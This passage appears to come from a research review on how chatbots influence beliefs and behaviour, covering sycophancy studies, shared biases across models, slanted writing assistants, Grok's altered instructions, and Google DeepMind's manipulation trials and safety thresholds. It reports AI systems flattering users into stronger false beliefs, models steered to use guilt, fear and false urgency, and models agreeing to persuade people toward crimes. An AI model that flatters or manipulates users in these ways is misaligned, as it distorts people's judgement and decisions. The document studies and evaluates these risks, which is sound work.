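| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 for five days | Memory, a profile or neither | None |

Only Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned some people to use no chatbot, but their main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. None of the trials had a group that spent the same amount of time reading or watching television. The attachment measured in these trials could therefore be stronger than what people feel for a favourite presenter, or about the same.

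### Flattery that fits each reader

Books can flatter their readers too, but every reader gets the same flattery. A self-help book may tell everyone who buys it that they deserve better, whether they were wronged or did the wrong, and a horoscope's compliments are vague enough to suit almost anybody. A sycophantic chatbot bases its flattery on what each user tells it. If Ruth and her neighbour fall out over the road charge, each can describe the quarrel to the same chatbot and be told that the other is being unreasonable.

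AI agreement pushes people further in whichever direction they already lean, which makes its influence hard to see in an average. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Steve Rathje and others in which sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme. Researchers can look for a partisan channel's influence in a shift in the vote, because the channel pushes its viewers in one direction.

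In most of the groups of conversations where Claude encouraged false beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation continued, because the user added to the belief after each confirmation. Books and broadcasts can't respond to a user in this way, but people can, and flatterers did so long before computers. Since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment responded the same way whether they thought a person or an AI had agreed with them, the difference may be that flattery is now available at any hour, not that it affects people in a new way.

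Researchers don't know whether the effect of a chatbot's agreement builds up over months. The people who talked with the sycophantic chatbot for three weeks felt a little more understood over time, but they didn't become more certain of their opinions, which suggests that the effect on certainty didn't build up. They were also no more certain than the neutral group. However, they chose from 16 different dilemmas, so few of them can have discussed the same grievance every time, as someone in a real quarrel might.

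## What changes when a few models answer millions of people in private?

When a few models answer millions of people, a bias the models share can shift average opinion even if it is too small for any one user to notice. In experiments, writing assistants with a built-in opinion changed their users' views. But the best evidence of a change across a whole population concerns the words people use, and nobody has yet shown a comparable change in their beliefs.

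Chatbots draw on a few sources, as broadcasting does, and give advice in private, as friends do. But a broadcaster's critics can hear the same programme as everyone else, and each friend makes different mistakes.

| Where residents hear about the road charge | Number of sources | Can others check what they heard? | What happens to errors across the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | A few | Yes | Everyone gets the same error, and somebody can correct it in public |
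| Friends | Thousands | Rarely | Many errors cancel out |
| Chatbots | A few | Rarely | Answers vary, but a shared lean remains |

Chatbot answers can differ from each other and still lean the same way. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that each user gets a unique response, but all the responses come from the same underlying distribution. One answer tells a user almost nothing about a shared lean, just as one throw of a loaded die tells you almost nothing about how it is weighted.

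### How a small lean adds up

Suppose 10,000 people in Ruth's city each ask for advice about the road charge before a vote on it. Each answer raises or lowers the person's support, typically by about 5 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

If everyone asks a different friend, and the friends' errors are independent and favour neither side, most of these shifts cancel out. The average shift across the city is typically 5 ÷ √10,000, or 0.05 points.

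Now suppose everyone asks the same chatbot. Its answers vary just as much, but on average they favour the charge by half a point:

**average shift = shared lean ± remaining chance = 0.5 ± 0.05 points**

Ruth couldn't detect this lean. About 54% of the answers would push people towards the charge and 46% away from it, so someone would have to compare around 400 answers before the difference clearly stood out from chance. Adding more users wouldn't remove the lean either. With a million users, random variation in the average would shrink to 0.005 points, but the lean would still be 0.5 points.

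The chatbot could do this while giving each person better advice than a friend would. If friends' answers were typically off by 10 points, they would be half as reliable as the chatbot, but their errors would average out to only 0.1 points across the city. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes a formal version of this argument to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgements would.

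The half-point is an assumption, not an estimate. The example also flatters the friends, who may all read the same newspaper.

### Do different models lean the same way?

People use several chatbots, so their biases might partly cancel out. This depends on how closely the models' errors match. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model on 50 forecasting questions. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

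**independent equivalents = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)**

Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ [1 + 9 × 0.68]), and 10,000 copies would be worth only about 1.5. The ten copies working together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the companies train their models on much of the same text and then refine them in similar ways.

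But human forecasters would make correlated errors too, because when an unexpected event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models can agree a great deal because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The forecasting results suggest that a second chatbot is a weaker check on the first than it seems, but they can't show that three chatbots are more alike than three human experts.

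Models also share some general views about the world. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models from six companies. The models agreed on about half of the 119 positions in one questionnaire. In the other, they described the world as less good, less safe, less enticing and less alive than a sample of 5,171 people did, and they differed from each other less than people do. A Llama model's answers were close to people's before post-training and bleaker after it. This suggests that post-training causes the bleaker answers, although the researchers made this comparison for only one model.

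The models' answers differed on some questions. Only DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, gave answers that endorsed collectivism, and Claude Opus 5 rated the world about as good and safe as people do. Switching models would therefore change some of the leanings a user encounters, but not all.

It is unclear whether users absorb any of this. A model that rates the world as unsafe on a questionnaire may still give ordinary advice about a road charge. But people can pick up a bias from a machine in simple tasks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. To test whether chatbots have a slow effect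 like the cultivation that Gerbner attributed to television, researchers would need to randomise people's chatbot use for months.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A model's slant can also spread through what its users write. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw phrases suggested by GPT-3 and could accept them word by word. The researchers had set up GPT-3 to favour one side.

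Afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, a difference of 0.22 SD on the full scale. The critical assistant shifted people the other way by 0.19 SD. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so most hadn't just let the assistant write for them. Few noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

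Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". They contrast it with a campaign, in which somebody designs a message for an audience, because a model can favour an opinion by accident. In this experiment, however, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, and 86% of the complete sentences it suggested took the assigned side. The result shows what effect a heavily slanted assistant can have, but it doesn't establish the effect of ordinary assistants.

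Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran two more experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, an assistant favoured standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with it ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The AI's arguments had less effect on another group, who read them as a list before writing.

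This comparison helps show whether AI influences people by a different process from print, since the arguments were the same and only the way people encountered them changed. Opinions may have shifted because people infer them partly from what they have just written. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions, so seeing the suggestions may be enough. But those users chose to ignore the assistant, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways.

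In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. They also warned some people, either before or after the task, that the assistant was biased, but neither warning reduced its influence. Warnings worked better in the political conversations that Orchinik and Rand studied, perhaps because people recognize a chatbot's argument as something to resist but see a half-finished sentence as help. Nobody has measured how long these assistants' influence lasts.

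Mor Naaman, who worked on all these experiments, told Science News that flipping an election takes only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). That could be true in a very close race, but those people would first have to write about the election with a slanted assistant. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had little effect partly because its subject rarely came up.

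### How AI changes the way writers come across

An ordinary writing assistant changes what readers think the writer believes, even without an instruction to take a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults each write paragraphs about three political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version, based on the person's rating of the issue, their notes or their finished paragraph. People could edit each AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of the versions. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

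About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. With AI help, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 3.7 points less angry, on 100-point scales. Their paragraphs also seemed 23.4 points more informative.

If Ruth and her neighbour disagree about an issue and each ask a chatbot to help them write to the council about it, both letters will probably sound more certain than the ones they would have written alone. The average opinion in the letters doesn't move left or right, but the two sides seem further apart.

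AI also made the writers seem more alike. Readers' ratings varied less for the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of 29 measures, partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. It made people who had seemed unsure look 18.3 points more confident, but those who already seemed confident gained only 2.6 points. The three models distorted people's writing by almost the same amount and never in clearly opposite directions, so switching between them would have made little difference.

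Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme. Yet writers who were warned about this edited no more often and were just as likely to prefer the AI's version. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the model wrote several drafts and automatically picked the one likely to distort the writer's position least. But people then preferred the AI's version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the chosen drafts also made them seem less clear and confident. A company that follows its users' preferences therefore has little reason to fix the exaggeration.

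The distortion also affects people who never use AI. In another experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI versions changed opinions by 1.41 points more than the paragraphs people wrote themselves. This difference came entirely from the AI versions that distorted the writer most. A survey of chatbot users would miss this effect on their readers.

### From chatbots into speech

Habits people pick up from a chatbot in private can show up when they speak in public. Yakura and colleagues, whose data now run to April 2026, analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. For each word ChatGPT tends to overuse, they estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT, based on words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release.

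In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. Sports podcasts showed no rise in "delve", which suggests the change began among people who read or wrote a lot of AI text.

To see whether a chatbot could cause such a change, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Later, with no chatbot present, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, although only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People copy words from human partners to a similar degree, but millions of people talk to the same chatbot.

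Use of "delve" in the same podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level. By then people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed common. A shared habit can fade once people notice it, but a slant in opinion may never be as noticeable as an odd word.

A change in vocabulary doesn't show that people's ideas have become more alike. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models produce a narrower range of text and code than they learned from. But typing may account for some of the narrowing in what their users say. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between 203 business students and an AI that took the opposite side. Students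 who spoke repeated themselves more than those who typed, but covered a wider range of ideas. Most of that difference in range reflected how much more they said, though some remained after the researchers accounted for length.

The students chose whether to speak or type. Most did both at different times, so the researchers could compare the same student speaking and typing, but students may have chosen to speak when they had more to say. The study also included no debates without AI. More importantly, it measured the range of ideas within one student's debate, while the worry about AI is that different people will end up with the same ideas. That could happen even if each student's debate covered a wide range.

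### One changed instruction

A company can slant all of its chatbot's conversations at once. According to Newsday, Grok's off-topic claims about South Africa in May 2025 began after someone at its maker, xAI, changed the chatbot's instructions early on a Wednesday. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck asked Grok "is this true?" about a photo from a dog show, she got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The replies had apparently stopped by Thursday. Late that day xAI said the change was unauthorised, and it began publishing Grok's instructions.

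People noticed so quickly because the replies were irrelevant, nearly identical and public. As *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) explains, users of the social network X can call on Grok in the middle of a discussion, and its answer appears in the same thread. Anyone could see that strangers asking about baseball and television were getting nearly the same reply. In a private app, each of them might have taken the reply for a glitch.

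Users also caught subtler changes. In February 2025 they found an instruction that had briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In July, Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok's answers had moved to the right after it received new instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased.

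To measure that shift systematically, the *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under the different instructions xAI had used over time, as The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on about a third, mostly social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). The users had been broadly correct, but no single user could have seen the mixed pattern. Reporters could run the test because they had the old instructions. If a company changed a model's lean through training instead, they would have no such text to compare.

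### Was influence ever less concentrated?

Broadcasters and publishers, such as Globo in Brazil, concentrated influence long before chatbots did. Yakura and colleagues think that many people talking with a few AI systems is closer to early broadcasting than to online networks where people talk with each other. On this view, chatbots bring back concentrated influence after a few decades of greater variety.

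Users can also check an answer in a way that television viewers could not. Ruth can put the same question to a second chatbot in a minute, and if the first one made up the exemption, the second answer may well reveal the error. This works for mistakes that only one model makes, but much less well for a bias that models share, such as the exaggerated confidence that Röttger and colleagues found in all three models. Ruth would also need a reason to check, and most people in the writing experiments thought the slanted suggestions were balanced.

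Central control also lets a company correct mistakes quickly. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o from all users within days, whereas a book with errors can remain on shelves for years.

Television networks were easier to examine than chatbots are. A channel's critics could see its slant because they watched the same broadcasts as its fans, and the channel kept recordings. La Ferrara and colleagues could go back through Globo's old serials, but researchers can't review the answers a chatbot gave its users last year unless the company shares them.

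## What do current tests of AI influence measure, and what do they miss?

Current tests can show how often a model attempts manipulation and how much it influences paid participants in one sitting. They show little about the effects of months of use or about unintended influence. Outsiders can't read most private conversations with chatbots, so companies and regulators depend on these tests, yet the most common ones have no human participants.

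Gausen lists five methods for testing AI influence, from least to most demanding. Researchers can check whether a model refuses to influence people, let it talk with a simulated user, have experts try to provoke bad behaviour, study records of real use, or run randomised trials with people. The first two are the most common because developers can run them regularly. But the effect of an argument also depends on who reads it, what they already think and how long they spend with the system, so Gausen considers randomised trials the best way to measure it.

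### Google DeepMind's trial in three countries

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments covered three domains. In public policy, British participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

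Everyone first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three groups:

- The control group turned over cards with short arguments or reviews favouring one side.
- The "unsteered" group talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side but was under orders not to deceive them or invent facts.
- The "steered" group talked with Gemini when it had such a goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

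"Unsteered" therefore doesn't describe an ordinary chatbot, which has no hidden goal.

Participants gave their view again after at least five turns of conversation, or after the cards. For those who had started out opposed to the assigned side, success meant crossing the midpoint of the scale. For those who had started out neutral or in agreement, it meant moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These cut-offs hide how far people moved. A shift from 51 to 49 counts as changing sides, but a shift from 5 to 45 doesn't.

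Participants then had two chances to act. First, they could sign a petition or ask to consult an adviser for free. Then they could donate their bonus to a campaign group, stake it on their investment plan or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

| Outcome | Cards | Unsteered chat | Steered chat |
|---|---|---|---|
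| **Policy:** opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Others whose view grew stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Signed a petition for the assigned side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** opponents who changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Others whose view grew stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
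| **Health:** opponents who changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Others whose view grew stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 316 people in the steered group strengthened their view and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 in the card group:

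**odds ratio = (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) = about 4.8**

This doesn't mean that chat worked on nearly five times as many people. The share rose from 17% to 49%, or about 2.9 times.

Chat changed views more than the cards did in policy and finance. In health, only the steered chat made more people change sides than the cards did, and the unsteered chat strengthened fewer views than the cards. The health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they were presented as reviews from a focus group. Participants also rated the unsteered Gemini's knowledge at only 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health made it duller to talk to. Chat's weaker results in health could therefore be due to persuasive cards or a cautious model, and they don't show that people are hard to influence about their health.

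Only two of the six measures of action, signing the petition and staking the bonus, showed a statistically significant gain. Both are hard to interpret. The researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final view, so some of the extra signatures for the assigned side would have come from people who had changed sides, even if the chat had made nobody keener to act. The investment measure appears to count everyone who staked money on their plan, including those who had ignored Gemini's advice.

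Results also differed between countries. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indians were more likely to act, although fewer strengthened their views. These comparisons combine participants who used a chatbot with those who read cards, so they show that the populations respond differently to such studies, but not that chatbots have a bigger advantage over cards in one country than in another.

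### More manipulation, hardly more success

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often Gemini attempted manipulation. They had a language model check its replies about policy for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

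At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of steered replies and 8.8% of unsteered ones.

The steered model used these cues more than three times as often, yet it persuaded 49% of opponents to change sides, compared with 46% for the unsteered model, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's views, while those that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. These correlations don't prove that appeals to fear make a model less persuasive, since it may use them when someone is already resisting.

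How often a model attempts manipulation (its propensity) is a poor guide to how much it changes people (its efficacy). A chatbot that persuaded Ruth by listing real exemptions would have a propensity score of zero, while one that made her feel guilty about her father's lungs would score high even if she closed the app in annoyance.

The count of cues is uncertain. The judging model was right 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. People find these cases hard too. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judging model and −0.05 with laypeople. If the judge makes similar mistakes on steered and unsteered replies, the gap between them is still informative, but the exact rates are not.

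### When another model plays the user

Simulated users cost much less than human participants, and researchers can expose them to behaviour that would be unethical in a human trial. Akbulut and colleagues had language models play participants with varying expertise and resistance to advice. Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its steered replies to these simulated users and 22.3% of its unsteered ones. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. When Gemini's only goal was to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%.

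The simulation ranked the two conditions correctly but greatly overstated how often the cues appeared. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. A developer could still use the method to check whether a new model manipulates more than the last one. The method can't show whether the manipulation works, because a simulated participant that writes "you've convinced me" has no vote or savings at stake.

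Some tests involve no human participants. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) measures manipulation with OpenAI's game MakeMeSay, in which one model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword. The first model can't use the word, and it loses if the other guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small Grok model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, but acknowledges that the test is particularly simple.

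Trials with people give good reason to doubt that conclusion. Grok 4 did little better at this game, yet it strongly raised belief in conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues. Grok 4.20 was among the models in the contest that AI won against champion debaters. Getting a machine to say a secret word is evidently a different skill from changing a person's mind. Skill at the game may not even predict how well AI gets secrets out of people. AISI had 16,000 people play games in which they had a reason to withhold information from an AI partner, and Gausen describes AI's ability to extract that information as superhuman.

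The results of flattery tests also depend heavily on the questions. In one of xAI's tests, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4% of cases. In another, xAI compared Grok's replies to two users with opposite beliefs, for example about whether aliens exist, and the replies differed substantially in 35% of cases. A company that published only the first figure would make the model look far less prone to flattery.

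Other benchmarks measure only whether a model agrees to try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes a test, first released in August 2025, with requests ranging from arguing that cake is better than pie to recruiting for terrorism. Advanced models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily agreed to persuade somebody else to commit one. When the researchers tested newer models, GPT and Claude did better than their earlier versions and Gemini did worse. Such a test works well for finding gaps in a model's safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting messages would recruit anybody.

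### Changing minds and getting signatures

Most trials with people measure attitudes, usually with a rating scale. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether measuring attitudes is a good substitute for measuring what people do. They ran two experiments in Britain, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults. A chatbot tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on a topic such as nuclear weapons, the voting system or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on the petition's website. The control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling, before receiving the same invitation to sign.

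In the first experiment, talking with the chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points and donations by 8 pence per person. In the second, which tested newer models and different instructions, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points, but attitudes to the petitions moved by only 0.15 standard deviations.

These gains in signatures are larger than the 5 to 7 points in Google DeepMind's trial, but that trial was a harder test because its control group had just read one-sided arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the chatbot with no message at all, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI's skill and how much from hearing about the petition for seven minutes. A leaflet or a volunteer might also have raised the number of signatures.

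In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions to the model. Telling it to give facts about the issue changed attitudes the most, as in the earlier British experiments, but produced the fewest signatures, a gain of 16.2 points. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would sign gained 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the methods gained 23.7. A developer who ranked the instructions by their effect on attitudes would therefore have put the one that got the fewest people to sign at the top.

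The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signatures was only 0.18 across the eight instructions, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment. Neither figure rules out a moderate link, because there were so few conditions to compare. The standard confidence intervals run from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the first and −0.5 to 0.6 for the second. The eight instructions also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so chance could have changed their ranking. Even a true correlation of zero between conditions wouldn't mean that people act without regard to their beliefs.

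Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This is better evidence that attitudes and actions respond differently. Canvassers likewise find it easier to get people to vote than to change whom they vote for. A rating scale alone would miss influence that leads people to act on views they already hold.

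Signing a petition is a small act, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

### What companies and regulators require

Google is unusual in having a formal threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if somebody could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably result in severe, large-scale harm. The company would have to judge that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing such a model to the public.

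Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. The April version also added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, though manipulation doesn't have one yet. Because the existing manipulation threshold concerns misuse, it leaves out harm from a chatbot that flatters its users without being told to.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold before the larger trial came out. In a study with 610 British participants, Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It used manipulative cues more often than the older model, even when not instructed to. The company bases its decision mainly on efficacy, so this increase did not bring the model closer to the threshold. The company concluded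 that the results were not near the alert level, but the report gives no figure for that level.

The study was also too small to offer much reassurance that persuasiveness isn't rising from one model to the next. Even if 421 people talked with each model and nearly half of them began opposed to its side, the share of those opponents who changed sides would have to rise by about 14 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is about as large as the unsteered chat's lead over cards in the later policy trial.

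OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures requires the company to measure how persuasive a new model is before release, though they may well prevent harm. Akbulut and colleagues report that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all mention manipulation or related risks in documents about their models. Without a shared test, readers can't use these documents to compare the companies' models.

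European law focuses on harmful influence. For example, the ban on manipulative AI in Article 5 of the AI Act has a threshold of significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four major risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess: harmful manipulation, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI.

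Akbulut and colleagues point out that both texts define manipulation mainly by its outcome, which makes it hard to test models for. An ethical experiment can't cause significant harm, so researchers have to use small stakes, such as a £3 bonus, and infer what might happen with a person's savings. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that minor harm to many people could add up to serious harm for a society. A trial that studies participants one at a time can't measure that total directly.

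### What the tests leave out

Google's threshold concerns changes "over the course of interactions with the model", but Google's trials gave each person one session and measured the result immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues did the same, although a petition signature remains even if the person forgets the conversation. Without a follow-up, nobody knows how many of the people who changed sides on facial recognition still held their new view a month later.

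The trials also don't measure reach, because both projects paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit AI's influence on behaviour more than the choice of technique does.

Trials with people are also slow. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* includes a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro dated February 2026, a month before the company published its large trial of the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. A card for Gemini 4 Argon followed in October. Automated tests can keep up with model releases, which helps explain why companies use them despite their faults.

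Few of the tests on people cover languages other than English. The British petition experiments required fluent English, and the published cards and petitions for India are in English, although most Indians speak another language at home. xAI tests whether Grok refuses harmful requests in six languages, including Arabic and Chinese, but that doesn't measure whether a model persuades people better in one language than another. All of these trials also used typed text, so they provide no evidence about chatbots that speak.

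Google DeepMind's cards are the closest these tests come to an older medium, but six short arguments are no more like a book than the 200-word texts in the earlier British experiments. None of these tests included a group that read a chapter or watched a full television programme, so we can use their scores to rank chatbots against each other but not against older media.

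## Which measurements would show a shift early?

Two measurements would give the best evidence that the character of AI's influence had changed, but nobody seems to have made either yet. One is a trial that compares the effects of having a live conversation with those of reading its transcript. The other is a panel that follows people for a year or more, with some randomly assigned to use AI less. Some faster measures exist, such as audits of chatbots' answers and counts of what people ask, but they mostly detect changes in the amount of influence.

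Researchers need to start measuring before a shift happens, or they will have nothing to compare it with. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm public information. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, all in one-off laboratory experiments. Much larger trials have followed, but researchers usually changed the topic, the instructions or the control group along with the model.

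| Measure | What it could detect | Who could run it | Time to a result | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial repeated on every model | A stronger effect per conversation, and its source | A public institute or universities | Weeks | Separate trials, but no fixed series |
| Prompt audits | A new lean or new errors in answers | Anyone with access to the chatbots | Days | Audits by journalists and fact-checkers |
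| Usage counts | More requests for advice on contested matters | AI companies, or pollsters more roughly | Weeks | Occasional reports |
| Long panels | Effects that build up slowly | Universities, ideally with a company | A year or more | Trials of up to eight weeks |
| Tests without AI | Dependence and weaker judgement | Universities | Months | Short experiments |
| Living review | Trends across many trials | Independent researchers | As trials appear | A first release in November 2026 |

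### One trial, repeated on every model

The first proposal is to run the same trial whenever a major model appears. Each round would randomly assign people to one of six groups:

- a chat about gardening, as the control
- a static text that stays the same in every round
- a live conversation with the new model
- a live conversation with the new model, slowed to human speed and length
- the transcript of a live conversation with someone who had the same main worry
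- a live conversation with an older model, kept as a reference

If the live conversation's lead over the static text grew from round to round, conversation would be gaining influence relative to print. Comparison with the slowed group would show how much of the lead depends on volume, and comparison with the transcript group would show how much depends on taking part in the conversation.

The slowed AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested matched the debaters' pace but made more claims, and its conversations lasted 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. A stricter version would also limit turns and claims. An occasional extra round could separate the effect of length from that of delay by giving one group long replies after a wait and another group short replies immediately.

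The reference model controls for changes in people and issues. If its effect rises along with the new model's, the cause is probably a change in the participants or the news. Researchers should choose an open model that they can store themselves, since a company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts.

Small changes in the set-up could easily look like a change in AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues, so a new set of issues could double or halve it. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the AI's side (the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable (the 75th), so a round that recruited more opponents would make AI look stronger. To keep rounds comparable, organisers could replace one or two issues at a time and weight each round to the same mix of starting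 opinions.

Where participants come from may matter as much. Before their field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested single conversations about a universal basic income with people on a paid-survey website. DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. The overt conversation on the same topic at the end of the field experiment moved people by 0.36 SD. Other details may have differed, but a reader who didn't know where the participants came from might conclude that AI had become much less persuasive.

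Refusals can also lower a model's average persuasive effect. GPT-5.2 mostly declined when Costello and colleagues asked it to promote conspiracy theories, so its result reflects its safeguards and gives little evidence of how well it could persuade. Each round should therefore report how often the model argued its assigned side, as well as how much people's views changed.

### How many people a trial needs

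A trial that is too small will miss a shift even if everything else about it is right. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

**n per group = 15.68 × (1 − R²) ÷ d²**

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations, and R² is the share of the variation in final answers that people's earlier answers explain. A trial sized with this formula has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The 15.68 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the factor of 2 from the random error in both groups.

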